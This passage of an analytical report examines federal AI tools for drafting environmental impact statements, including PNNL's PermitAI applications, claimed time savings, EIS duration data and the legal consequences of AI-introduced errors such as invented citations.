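The saved hours may be useful even if they don't lead to earlier publication. The plutonium statement in the Los Alamos example describes the laboratory in twelve subsections, so saving 1 to 5 hours on each would free 12 to 60 hours of specialists' time on that description alone. For an agency short of biologists, that could matter more than publishing sooner.

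### How long an EIS takes, and why

The Council on Environmental Quality's January 2025 report appears to be its latest on EIS durations. It covers 1,903 final statements from 2010 through 2024 and measures the time from the notice of intent to the final EIS.

| Year of final EIS | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time (years) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
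| Finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

The median fell by 17 months in five years, before any of the three tested agents was on the market. Agencies finished 118 of the 1,903 statements in a year or less, but took between 13 and 14 years to finish 15 others.

In September 2026, the Clean Air Task Force found a median of 2.75 years for low-carbon energy projects and 1.75 years for the solar projects among them. These times run to the agency's decision rather than the final EIS, so they are not directly comparable with the Council's.

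Neither organisation can say exactly what causes the delays. The Council on Environmental Quality says work may stop because of the agency, the applicant, Congress or a cooperating agency, and sometimes in response to public controversy or the needs of states, tribes and local communities. Agencies haven't consistently recorded these pauses, so the 26 months include an unknown amount of idle time. The Council also says some reviews take longer because the proposed project or its funding changes.

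The Clean Air Task Force points to causes of delay outside NEPA, including financing, agency staffing, coordination, supply chains and local acceptance. It adds that poor data have kept researchers from working out which steps of a review cause delay. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over the life of a project.

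Few of these are writing problems, though some create more writing. If a company moves its pipeline route, several finished sections may be out of date, and an agent could help redraft them. But someone first has to survey the new route, and a survey of nesting birds has to wait for the nesting season. Agents might help most where there are too few staff, by letting the same specialists cover more sections.

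Changing how agencies organise reviews may save much more time. The Clean Air Task Force compared standard EISs with "tiered" ones, which build on an earlier, broader review of a whole programme or region. The median time was 1,087 days for standard statements and 593 for tiered ones. That difference of about 16 months is roughly four times the most that a 15 percent cut in drafting time could save from the 2024 median. The comparison overstates the saving from tiering because it leaves out the time spent on the broader review, and the samples are small. It is still better evidence than there is for the drafting claim, because it uses recorded dates.

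None of these durations include time spent on lawsuits, because opponents normally sue after the agency has made its decision. The Clean Air Task Force warns that rushing a review can increase the risk of a lawsuit. If faster drafting let more errors through, a court case could take far more time than the agent had saved.

### "From months to weeks"

OpenAI expects the average time to approval for federally reviewed infrastructure to fall "from months to weeks" over time as PermitAI's applications improve. It does not attribute this fall to the 15 percent saving. Even so, the expectation does not fit well with the record on EISs.

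An EIS takes years, and cutting 26 months to eight weeks would mean removing 93 percent of the time. Approval also requires a formal decision after the EIS is finished, which took agencies a median of another 2.8 months, or about 12 weeks, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. Approval would therefore take months even if an AI system could produce the whole statement overnight.

"Months" is a better description of environmental assessments, the middle level of review. The Clean Air Task Force found that these took a median of 10 months for low-carbon energy projects, so finishing in eight weeks would mean cutting the time by about 80 percent. Categorical exclusions, which make up most energy-related reviews, already take days or weeks.

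Reviews can be very fast if an agency changes its procedures. According to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced a plan to finish EISs within a month, and the department approved one environmental assessment after 14 days. The department has since put its changes to NEPA reviews into a final rule.

The Clean Air Task Force objects that federal agencies have weakened their requirements for public and tribal input, coordination and scientific analysis to go faster. Such changes make OpenAI's prediction hard to test. If approval times do fall to weeks, the shorter process could explain most of the drop, even though people might credit it to AI.

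### The 50 and 94 percent savings

PNNL reports much larger savings for three of its other PermitAI tools. In the same slides, it claims "around 50% efficiency gains in NEPA research" for SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA, which let users search past reviews and ask questions about them. It also claims average time savings of 94 percent for CommentNEPA, which sorts public comments.

Both figures appear under the heading "Beta Testing Feedback Summary". The other items listed for the search tools are more than 700 testers, over 200,000 page visits and remarks such as "Easy to navigate and use", so the 50 percent probably reflects what testers said rather than timed work. It is also unclear whether the figure means 50 percent more research in the same time, which would cut the time per question by a third, or half the time per question, which would double the output.

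PNNL sometimes applies the number more widely. Its *Accelerating Environmental Permitting Through AI-driven Data Enrichment* credits PermitAI's applications in general with gains of "up to 50%", as does another of the slides, which covers research, comments and drafting together. This figure doesn't match the separate claims of 94 percent for comments and up to 15 percent for drafting.

The claim about comments is better supported. *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (Parker, Miracle and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff review comments by hand. They number each letter, record who sent it, and mark the passages that raise a point for a specialist to consider. They then give each of those passages its own number and a subject, such as groundwater or waste. The paper's early tests checked whether AI models marked and sorted the same passages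 as people did, but did not measure how long the work took.

A year later, PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025) gave a baseline of about five minutes of human work per comment. If the 94 percent saving uses that baseline, about 18 seconds per comment remain. PNNL reports a processing speed of more than 2,500 comments an hour, or about 1.4 seconds each, which would leave a person about 17 seconds to check each one. That is enough time to glance at the category but hardly enough to reread a letter. The savings cover only sorting and summarising, and agency staff still have to write the responses.

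How much checking the tool needs depends on what it misses. In a partial test in April 2025, an early version processed 250 letters in about five minutes. When it marked text as a comment, the experts had marked the same text 78 to 79 percent of the time. But the tool found only 19 to 20 percent of the text the experts marked.

PNNL explains that experts tend to select more text than the tool and that a single sentence can carry a paragraph's main point, so the tool didn't necessarily miss four-fifths of the points people raised. Still, it marked a smaller share of the text in longer letters, which often contain detailed objections. If staff have to reread the letters to find missed comments, they lose much of the 94 percent saving. PNNL says in more recent slides that the tool now classifies comments "generally similarly" to experts in more than ten real uses, but the slides include no new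 accuracy scores.

A large saving is more plausible for comments than for drafting. Sorting thousands of letters is repetitive, and many mistakes only put a comment in the wrong category. PNNL (2025) forecast in March of that year that CommentNEPA would initially save hundreds of hours per project. At five minutes per comment, 300 hours covers 3,600 comments, a realistic number for a controversial project. But someone has to check every acreage and distance in an EIS section against its source, however quickly the agent wrote it.

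### A trial that would settle the question

The way to find out how much time an agent saves is to time people with and without one. A good trial for EIS drafting would work roughly like this:

1. Agencies supply sections from statements now in preparation, so that neither the experts nor the agent can look up a published answer.
2. A random draw decides whether the expert drafts each section with an agent or without one. Every expert does some of both, which keeps fast and slow writers from distorting the comparison. Experts working without an agent keep their usual tools, including old statements to copy from.
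3. The clock covers all human work on the section, from writing the agent's instructions to the last correction before a senior specialist accepts it.
4. Other experts grade the accepted versions and check facts against the sources, without knowing which ones involved an agent.
5. The drafters estimate their time savings before and after, to show how far such estimates can be trusted.

The trial would have to be fairly large because drafting times vary so much. Suppose about two-thirds of sections take between 40 percent less and 65 percent more than the typical time. By a standard calculation, the trial would then need about 150 sections in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 15 percent saving. At 20 hours per section, the 300 sections would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Comparing sections of similar difficulty would reduce the number needed.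 This is a lot of work, but small for a programme meant to change how the whole government writes these documents.

Researchers have run trials of this kind in other professions. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers working on software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

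Those programmers used tools from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how fast people work with today's models. It still shows that skilled people can misjudge whether tools sped them up or slowed them down, even when they have just done the work. The 15 percent figure probably rests on estimates too, from experts who graded drafts but, as far as the published record shows, never timed themselves finishing one.

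Results were much better for legal writing, which is closer to an EIS. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without AI. Productivity, which combined quality and time, rose 34 to 140 percent in the tasks where the gain was statistically significant. One of the two AI tools also led to more invented material in the students' work. EIS experts might well save less time, because specialists have less to gain from help than students do.

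An EIS trial may get harder to run the longer agencies wait. When METR, the nonprofit behind the programming study, tried to repeat it with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. METR thought AI was by then probably speeding programmers up, but could no longer measure by how much because the remaining people and tasks were not typical. Most EIS drafters probably don't depend on agents yet, so a fair comparison should still be possible.

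## The drafting and checking tools offered to federal agencies

All six systems scored on DraftNEPABench run on commercial models. PNNL's own drafting software, WriteNEPA, is a separate program and one of eight applications that its PermitAI team has built for environmental reviews. Yet in its June press release, PNNL says that DraftNEPABench, SearchNEPA, EngageNEPA and CommentNEPA will speed up permitting decisions, and doesn't mention WriteNEPA.

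### NEPATEC, the collection behind the tools

Federal agencies have long kept their NEPA documents in separate computer systems, often in formats that software can't easily process. PNNL has gathered many of them into the NEPA Text Corpus (NEPATEC), which it uses to build its applications and benchmarks.

| Version | Released | Projects | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June 2024 | about 3,000 | 26,085 |
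| 2.0 | August 2025 | about 60,000 | 142,083 |
| 3.0 | 2026 | 81,347 | 188,330 |

PNNL calls the figures for version 3.0 preliminary. The often-quoted total of 120,000 documents comes from the technical report *NEPATEC v2.0*, but PNNL also gives 140,000 for the same version. The larger number probably counts files, since agencies often split a long EIS into several files. EISs make up 7 percent of the projects in version 2.0 but 88 percent of the pages.

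Each record has metadata labels, such as the lead agency, the place and the type of review. Someone describing Los Alamos could use them to find earlier Department of Energy statements about New Mexico without knowing their titles. Version 3.0 has 42 kinds of label, according to PNNL's *National Environmental Policy Act Text Corpus (NEPATEC3.0)*. They include the tribes involved and summaries of the alternatives and mitigation. The release also contains map images. Researchers can also use such labels to study the whole system. The Clean Air Task Force used version 2.0 to trace which departments work together on low-carbon energy reviews, and found the Department of the Interior at the centre.

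Language models produce many of the labels, and their prompts needed a lot of revision. The first prompt for finding a project's title gave the right answer 27 percent of the time. Automatic rewriting raised that to only 30 percent, and several more rounds of revision, some by hand, brought it to 91 percent. For EISs, PNNL reports that the final prompts for version 2.0 gave the right location in 112 of 118 checks and the right lead agency in 96 of 104.

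At that rate, a search limited to one agency could miss about one EIS in thirteen, and the user would have no sign that anything was missing. The true error rate may be higher if PNNL tested the prompts on the same documents it used to improve them.

### WriteNEPA

In August 2025, PNNL's drafting assistant was still only a plan, according to Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025). By the following May it had a name and a slot at the annual conference of the National Association of Environmental Professionals, as NAEP's *Session Presentations* (2026) shows. WriteNEPA produces first drafts for both EISs and environmental assessments. PNNL describes the process in its list of applications and in its slides, which together give roughly these steps:

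1. Someone defines the sources for the new project, such as environmental reports, websites and federal datasets.
2. The program generates a skeleton of the document, with set conventions for style, tone and formatting.
3. It extracts information from the defined sources and fills in the blanks.
4. It checks the draft against authorised sources through NEPA-MCP, PNNL's link to federal databases.
5. An expert verifies the draft and edits it for publication.

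A template would help with structure, where the retrieval baselines scored below 2 out of 5. It should also make missing information easy to spot. If the skeleton for the Los Alamos section contains the line "Technical Area 55 covers ___ acres" and the program can't find the acreage, the blank remains, whereas a system that writes freely can leave the subject out. But if the program fills the blank with the acreage of Technical Area 52, the sentence looks normal. PNNL promises a "fully auditable" draft, so the expert should at least be able to trace the number to its source.

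Templates work better for descriptions of a place than for sections that need judgement. It is fairly easy to leave a blank for acreage, but much harder to write a template for explaining why a longer route around a wetland is unreasonable.

PNNL does not appear to have published a DraftNEPABench score for WriteNEPA. Acharya and colleagues didn't test it, their released scripts don't cover it, and PNNL's publication list, which runs to April 2026, includes no evaluation of it.

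Claude Code's scores don't show how well WriteNEPA drafts, because WriteNEPA follows a different procedure and may use a different model. PNNL's descriptions of the tool don't name its model. The PermitAI team says it prefers to develop small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and PNNL lists drafting among their uses. If WriteNEPA uses one of these, its drafts could be much weaker than those of a leading commercial agent. Its template and defined sources could also make them better.

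PNNL could test WriteNEPA on DraftNEPABench with fairly little extra work, since it already has the tasks, rubrics and grading scripts. It would have to block WriteNEPA's access to the published sections, some of which are probably in NEPATEC.

### PermitReg and outdated law

Some of the benchmark's published sections contained outdated regulatory information, and an agent that learns from old statements can easily repeat it. PermitReg, PNNL's tool for catching such errors, compares the legal citations in a document with the United States Code, the Code of Federal Regulations, Federal Register notices and executive orders, and reports whether each citation appears correct or may be incomplete, unsupported or outdated. PNNL also describes a service that suggests updates for the user to review.

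Software is well suited to this check because the current text of a regulation is public and the work is tedious. The check is also timely because the Department of the Interior has rewritten its NEPA procedures, so drafters can no longer safely copy legal paragraphs from old impact statements.

PermitReg covers only law, however. The experts' complaints about faulty in-text citations in Gemini CLI's drafts were not limited to legal sources, and the Los Alamos section relies mainly on earlier environmental statements and the laboratory's own reports. PermitReg wouldn't detect a citation to the wrong section of one of those documents. PNNL's description of the tool gives no error rate, so an agency can't tell how many bad citations it misses or how many good ones it flags.

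### NEPA-MCP and missing data

DraftNEPABench gives the agent a list of references that the original drafters had found. NEPA-MCP helps with the earlier stage of finding out what is at a site. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to outside data and software. A user can give an agent a location and ask in ordinary language about wetlands, floodplains, endangered species, historic buildings or air quality, and the agent queries the relevant databases.

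The current version has 23 servers, each connecting to one source or group of sources, according to PermitAI's *NEPA MCP Toolkit*. The servers offer 56 tools, and the agent can combine up to 32 layers of data on one map. The software works with Claude Code and Codex, two of the agents in the benchmark, and with the programming editor VS Code. An agency could therefore add it to an agent that has a published benchmark score, but the score would not apply to the combination.

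Each map comes with a count of the layers the user requested and how many of them appeared, came back empty, arrived only in part or failed. For example, a wetlands layer for the area near a proposed power line is empty if the database has no wetlands there, but fails if the database is offline. Without that distinction, a model could easily write that the site has no wetlands when the database was offline. In PNNL's example, a map of an area around Chesapeake Bay, the user requested all 32 layers and 16 returned data, with no failures.

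An empty layer doesn't prove that a site has no wetlands, because the database may be incomplete or outdated. PermitAI warns users about this and tells them to confirm important findings against authoritative records. The count also won't help if the model doesn't use it when writing the draft.

NEPA-MCP can check only facts that are in its databases, which limits its value as the checking step in WriteNEPA. The databases are likely to include flood zones and protected areas. But the floor area of Los Alamos and the distance from its plutonium building to the nearest member of the public come from the laboratory's documents, so someone would have to check those figures against the documents.

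### The other applications

The remaining five tools do jobs that the benchmark doesn't test:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| SearchNEPA | Finds past reviews by topic, label or place, and answers questions about them with sources that the user can check |
| CommentNEPA | Finds duplicate letters, extracts the individual comments, and sorts and summarises them |
| PermitLex | Searches 857 federal court decisions on NEPA and extracts the faults that courts found in reviews |
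| PermitCE | Helps staff choose a categorical exclusion and check that it applies |
| EngageNEPA | Finds notices and public meetings by agency, date and place |

PermitCE could matter more than WriteNEPA because most energy-related reviews are categorical exclusions. Each exclusion involves far less writing than an EIS, but small savings on each would add up over tens of thousands of them.

### NEPABench, the wider set of tests

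PNNL counts DraftNEPABench among NEPABench's seven benchmarks, but the NEPABench dataset card (Acharya, Meyur and colleagues, 2026) lists nine tasks, none of which is drafting. The card splits the comment benchmark into three tasks, adds one on categorical exclusions and leaves out DraftNEPABench, which has its own download page. Running every task in the NEPABench download therefore doesn't test drafting.

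| Task | Number of items | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting comments | about 17,500 | Put each public comment in the right category |
| Finding comments | about 1,927 | Copy out the passages of a letter that make a substantive point |
| Summarising comments | about 1,780 | Write one summary of all the comments in a category |
| Data extraction (four tasks) | 3,072 | Fill in fields such as date, location and lead agency |
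| Question answering | 1,589 | Answer questions about EISs |
| Tribal names | not given | List the tribes named in a section |

These add up to roughly 25,900 items, not counting the tribal names, and two-thirds of them are comments to sort. The comments come from only four proceedings, including ones on a nuclear fuel plant and a solar energy plan. An average over all the items would mostly measure comment sorting, so it makes more sense to look at each task separately.

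The question-answering test can show whether a model's wrong answers come from the search for relevant text or from the model's use of that text. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* explains that GPT-4 generated the test's questions and answers from selected EIS passages. PNNL's evaluation software, MAPLE, can give a model no text, the whole document, passages found by a search, or the exact passage behind the question. If a model does well with the exact passage but badly with the search results, the problem is the search. DraftNEPABench has no such comparison, so it can't separate the two problems.

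Data extraction is easier to grade than drafting. An EIS has one lead agency and one publication date, so software can compare the answer with the known one without an AI judge interpreting a rubric. But good extraction results don't show that a model can draft well, because a model that reliably copies a date from a title page may still write a poor account of groundwater.

The test on tribal names covers omissions that a drafting score may not reflect. A draft with minor omissions can still get a 4 on DraftNEPABench's scale. A grader might well consider leaving out one tribe of eight minor, but the agency could then fail to consult a government with a stake in the project.

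### Who uses the tools

PNNL currently limits most of the applications to federal employees, who use them as beta testers. NEPA-MCP is open source and anyone can install it, and NEPATEC is also public. PNNL offers companies some of the other tools, including WriteNEPA, through partnership agreements. Its catalogue lists WriteNEPA's maturity as "Production/Beta", so it is unclear how finished the tool is. The catalogue may be out of date, because it also lists NEPA-MCP as unreleased, although PNNL published version 0.1.6 in September 2026.

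SearchNEPA, the oldest tool, has the most users. It had more than 200 testers in August 2025, according to PNNL's *PermitAI Ushers in a New Era for Faster, Better Federal Permitting* (2025). PNNL's more recent figures range from over 600 to over 700 users, who come from the departments of Energy, Agriculture and the Interior, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Army Corps of Engineers. These figures are for people with accounts, some of whom may have tried the tool only once.

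PNNL also names the Environmental Protection Agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration as testers for the programme as a whole. Its list combines testers that have joined with those still joining, and doesn't show which agencies are trying WriteNEPA.

CommentNEPA is the tool with the best-documented use. PNNL reports cases of its use at the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Land Management. In its descriptions of WriteNEPA, PNNL names no EIS that an agency drafted with the tool, though an agency could have used it without announcing it publicly.

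Agencies are also getting money for their own technology. In October 2026, *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported $83 million from the federal Technology Modernization Fund for four projects at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation, with aims that include faster permitting and wider use of AI. This funding shows that agencies want such tools, but not that they have chosen PNNL's.

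Some practitioners doubt that AI should draft at all. A presentation at the May 2026 NAEP conference listed "drafting full NEPA sections" and generic impact analysis as frivolous uses of AI. It listed exploring data, formatting, and summarising large datasets with human review as acceptable uses. By that standard, SearchNEPA and NEPA-MCP are acceptable, but WriteNEPA is frivolous.

The experts' comments on the benchmark drafts support part of this view, but "frivolous" seems too strong for simple descriptions such as air quality.

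## Legal responsibility for errors in AI-drafted reviews

The lead agency is legally responsible for everything in an EIS, no matter who or what drafted it. Under NEPA, a project's sponsor may prepare the statement, but the agency must evaluate it independently and "take responsibility for the contents". Opponents who find a false figure therefore sue the agency, not the consultant who ran the AI system or the company that sells it. The sponsor may still lose the project's approval if a judge finds the review inadequate.

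As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI-drafted NEPA document. The best guides are the ordinary law on mistakes in an EIS and an August 2026 ruling on citations to health studies that apparently don't exist.

### What a court asks of an EIS

NEPA lets a project sponsor sue over missed deadlines but has no general provision for challenging a review. Opponents mostly rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge final decisions by federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), the agency must have taken a "hard look" at the environmental consequences before it decided. The Supreme Court has said that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" action.

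The judge asks whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". The U.S. District Court (2026) for the District of Columbia sets out the usual test, which comes from a 1983 Supreme Court case. An agency fails it by doing any of the following:

- relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignoring an important aspect of the problem
- giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence it had
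- reaching a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion

A drafting error matters most when it makes the agency's explanation run counter to the evidence, for example when the EIS gives a different number from the bird survey in the agency's own file.

That file is the administrative record, the set of documents the agency had when it decided, and the judge generally looks at nothing else. The agency's lawyers can't defend the decision later with a better reason or source. When an agency loses, the court usually cancels, or "vacates", the decision, but it may instead leave the approval in place and send the matter back to the agency for correction. Courts less often issue injunctions, which order someone to stop work.

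### How Seven County changed the odds

In May 2025, the Supreme Court made NEPA cases harder for challengers to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The EIS ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court threw out the railway's approval because the agency had not studied the effects of extra drilling and refining closely enough. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the opinion for a majority of five.

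Under the opinion, courts must accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an EIS if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". This deference helps an agency less when the EIS contains a false number, such as a misreported count of heron nests, because that is an error of fact rather than a judgement about how much detail to include.

The part about remedies could help an agency much more. Even if an EIS falls short, a court need not cancel the project's approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have rejected the project after a fuller review. Opponents who find an invented study in an EIS may therefore have to explain how the agency could have decided differently without it.

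Agencies won 12 of the 13 appeals that NAEP, the professional association for environmental reviewers, counted as decided after Seven County in 2025. By mid-March 2026, lower courts had vacated only three agency actions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). People presumably wrote the reviews in these cases without AI, so the figures show how hard it is to win a NEPA case against an agency in general, not how judges would react to AI.

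*The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) traces judicial deference to agencies back to a 1976 case on coal leases, in which the Supreme Court left technical questions to the agencies' informed discretion. Xuereb objects to the recent changes because weaker review moves the costs of development onto other people instead of reducing them. Drafting errors can shift costs in the same way. If a court lets a wrong number stand because correcting it wouldn't have changed the agency's decision, people living near the project may still have made plans based on it.

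### Who writes the rules, and who writes the documents

Until 2025, agencies followed a common set of NEPA regulations, which the Council on Environmental Quality first issued in 1978. The Council removed them on April 11, 2025, and made the removal final in January 2026. Each agency now follows the statute and its own procedures.

The duties most relevant to AI errors still apply because they are in the statute. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) acknowledges that agencies must ensure the scientific integrity of their environmental documents and use reliable data. Citing a study that doesn't exist is hard to reconcile with either duty.

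Interior's rule took effect on February 24, 2026. It keeps a few provisions as binding regulations and leaves most of the department's procedures in a handbook, which officials can change more quickly. Reviews that were already well advanced continue under the old procedures.

One provision that Interior kept as regulation covers documents from applicants, the companies seeking an approval. Interior already accepted environmental assessments from applicants, and in July 2025 it began to accept whole EISs from them as well. The final rule confirms this, sets standards for contractors that Interior's bureaus hire, and lets a bureau without the right specialists ask another agency to verify an analysis.

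AI errors are harder to control when a company, rather than the agency, drafts the EIS. An agency that runs its own drafting tool can require staff to keep the sources and instructions. When a mining company submits a finished EIS, the agency may not know which paragraphs a language model wrote, and the company has an interest in a favourable answer. The agency is still responsible for the result, and its specialists have to check the document without having seen how it was written.

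### Two errors on the way to court

In the earlier example of a power line across a wetland, suppose surveyors found 140 pairs of herons nesting along the proposed route. An AI agent drafts the wildlife section and writes 14 pairs instead. It also cites a nonexistent study for the claim that herons return within a year of construction. The draft concludes that the effect on herons would be minor.

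A biologist could remove both errors in minutes by opening the survey and looking up the study. The errors would then have no legal consequences, because opponents can challenge only the final decision. But a biologist who checks only whether the section makes sense may well miss the errors, because fourteen pairs is a believable number and a study of returning herons is what one would expect to see there.

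An agency has to invite public comments when it announces an EIS, but at that stage there is no draft to check. The legal researcher Saren explains in *Using AI in NEPA Review* (2025) that the Council's old regulations also gave the public 45 days to comment on the draft. Environmental groups sued in December 2025, claiming that Interior has dropped the requirement to involve the public in draft EISs and eliminated the public's "vital role" in reviews (Center for Biological Diversity, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). If Interior publishes no draft, a local birdwatcher who knows there are far more than 14 pairs may not see the number until it is too late to correct it.

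The Interior Department can still choose to publish a draft. In *Environmental Groups Challenge Interior Department's New NEPA Procedures*, the law firm Paul Hastings advises applicants who expect strong opposition to work with the department on opportunities for comment, even where the procedures may not require them. This is also good advice for anyone drafting with AI, since outsiders who know the place can catch errors.

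Comments also affect later lawsuits. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that opponents generally can't rely on a flaw they failed to point out during the review, unless it was obvious. If the birdwatcher did write in and the agency kept the number anyway, the agency would be in a much worse position because it could no longer call the error an oversight.

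**The lawsuit.** By now the question is how much of the decision depended on the errors. These are likely outcomes, not settled rules:

| What is in the final EIS | What else is in the record | Likely legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| One table has 14 pairs | The analysis uses the correct 140 | Little or none |
| The whole analysis uses 14 | The survey found 140, and the agency called the effect minor because so few herons nest there | Serious, because the explanation contradicts the evidence |
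| The invented study | Two real studies support the same claim | Embarrassing, but probably not enough to overturn the approval |
| The invented study | Nothing else supports the claim, and the agency used it to reject the longer route | Serious, because a choice between alternatives has no evidence behind it |

A tenfold mistake in one table may be harmless, while a small mistake could matter a great deal if it moved the project across a legal threshold. If the herons were an endangered species, the wrong count could also end up in the separate Endangered Species Act review, which can restrict the project itself.

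Courts still cancel approvals over bad analysis. ArentFox Schiff's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* describes a case about logging 16,500 acres of pine forest near Yellowstone. The agencies had put off details they needed to comply with the law, and the judge found that these gaps were neither minor nor easy to separate from the core of the decision. An invented study that supports the choice of a project's route would have the same problem, but a wrong number in a single table would not.

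The December 2026 permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, may soon change the rules on remedies. In its October assessment of the bill, the environmental group NRDC (2026) objected to the changes to judicial remedies and warned that the bill could limit agencies' ability to deal with harms they discover later. If the final law has that effect, finding errors like the missing herons before approval would become more important.

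### Invented citations in federal documents

The closest case so far concerns grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services invited applications for these grants and required applicants to teach "body literacy", a public health idea about how healthy bodies function. Its notices cited seven articles in support. According to a declaration that the plaintiffs filed, five could not be found as cited. Two of those appeared to be made up, and three resembled articles in quite different journals.

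The U.S. District Court called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", though it made no finding about how the department had produced them. It concluded that the new policy was probably arbitrary and capricious. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked the department, within limits, from carrying out the policy until a final ruling.

It is unclear from the ruling whether the invented citations would have been enough by themselves, because the judge also found that the policy used vague terms, ignored evidence on abstinence-only teaching and departed from earlier policy without acknowledging it. The ruling was also preliminary, and the government had barely defended the policy's merits. Because it was not a NEPA case, the judge did not have to apply the extra caution that Seven County requires.

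Part of the ruling applies quite directly to NEPA, however. At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a milder reading of the new requirements. The judge refused to consider it because it came from the lawyer, not the department. An agency that had cited a non-existent heron study would face the same obstacle if its lawyers offered a real study in court.

Outside court, replacing a bad citation is easy. In May 2025, readers found citations to non-existent studies in the federal "Make America Healthy Again" report. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) describes an updated version that replaced them with real sources and presented the findings differently in some passages. This should worry anyone who relies on such documents, because if officials can find a new source for a conclusion after learning that the old one does not exist, the source may never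 have been the reason for the conclusion.

There is less evidence from environmental review. In *Beyond the hype*, a presentation at the May 2026 NAEP conference, Schramm (2026) said that agencies were already receiving AI-generated documents with fabricated citations, incorrect references to regulations and generic text that could describe any site. Schramm, an environmental consultant, is well placed to hear of such cases, but the slides don't identify any project or agency. They give reason to believe the problem exists but don't show how common it is.

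### Do human reviewers catch fluent errors?

The usual safeguard is to have a person check the AI's work. The Interior Department requires a "human-in-the-loop" under an order from Secretary Doug Burgum, discussed in Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*. The phrase could describe a manager who skims the section and signs it or a biologist who traces every number to the survey, but only the biologist would reliably find the missing herons.

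People sometimes fail to check AI-drafted text even when they have strong reasons to. In May 2026, lawyers for a former Homeland Security official apologised to a federal judge for a motion containing made-up quotations. One of them had used Anthropic's Claude to draft it and blamed "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). Agencies also have deadlines, and the main attraction of these tools is faster drafting.

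Such stories can't show how often review fails, because nobody reports the errors that reviewers catch. The trial by Schwarcz and colleagues is better evidence because it was an experiment. The law students could have checked their work for invented material before handing it in, yet those who used one of the two AI tools handed in more of it than those who worked without AI. The students were not experienced specialists, though, and the other tool did not have this effect, so the result depends on the tool as well as the reader.

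The DraftNEPABench experts noticed misplaced data and faulty citations, but they had a rubric and a published section to help them, which a reviewer of a new EIS does not have. The study also did not count the errors that the experts missed.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test how well human reviewers catch errors. Researchers could put known errors, such as swapped acreages and invented studies, into EIS sections and ask specialists to review them under realistic deadlines, telling only some reviewers that AI had written the sections. The share of errors each group found would be better evidence about human review than orders requiring it. Nobody appears to have published such a test for environmental statements.

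Even good reviewers would miss something in a long document. Suppose an EIS contains 20 AI errors and reviewers have a 90 percent chance of catching each one. If the catches are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Most of the missed errors would probably be harmless in court, but reviewers can't choose which ones they miss.

An invented study is quick to detect because someone only has to search for it. A real study that doesn't support the sentence citing it takes longer because someone has to read it. Someone also has to check each number against its source. At five minutes each, which is only a guess, checking the 26 facts in the Los Alamos task would take more than two hours. That is a large part of the 1 to 5 hours that an agent might save on a subsection, unless that estimate already accounts for checking. An agency can choose which facts to check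 most carefully, and a sensible one would begin with those that support a choice between alternatives or a finding that some harm is minor.

### How closely should a court look at the AI?

Saren doubts that the ordinary check is enough. Saren worries that an agency may be unable to explain how an opaque system reached its answer, and that statements without a "traceable rationale" will be especially vulnerable in court. The article proposes that judges decide legal questions for themselves and examine the technical side under the *Daubert* standard, which federal judges use to decide whether expert testimony is reliable enough to hear. They may ask, for example, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong.

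This proposal is not current law, and it fits some uses of AI better than others. If a model predicts where herons will nest in ten years, a judge needs its error rate, because there may be no other way to check the prediction. But a judge can check a language model's report of a survey against the survey itself, without knowing how the model works. DraftNEPABench would be of little help to a judge because its accuracy scores are grades from 1 to 5, not error rates.

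Saren also expects courts to be stricter because of *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws. But whether 14 or 140 pairs of herons nest by a power line is a question of fact, and in *Seven County* the Court told judges to defer to agencies on factual and technical matters. The argument for traceability is stronger than the prediction of stricter courts, because a judge who defers to an agency still needs to see what the agency relied on.

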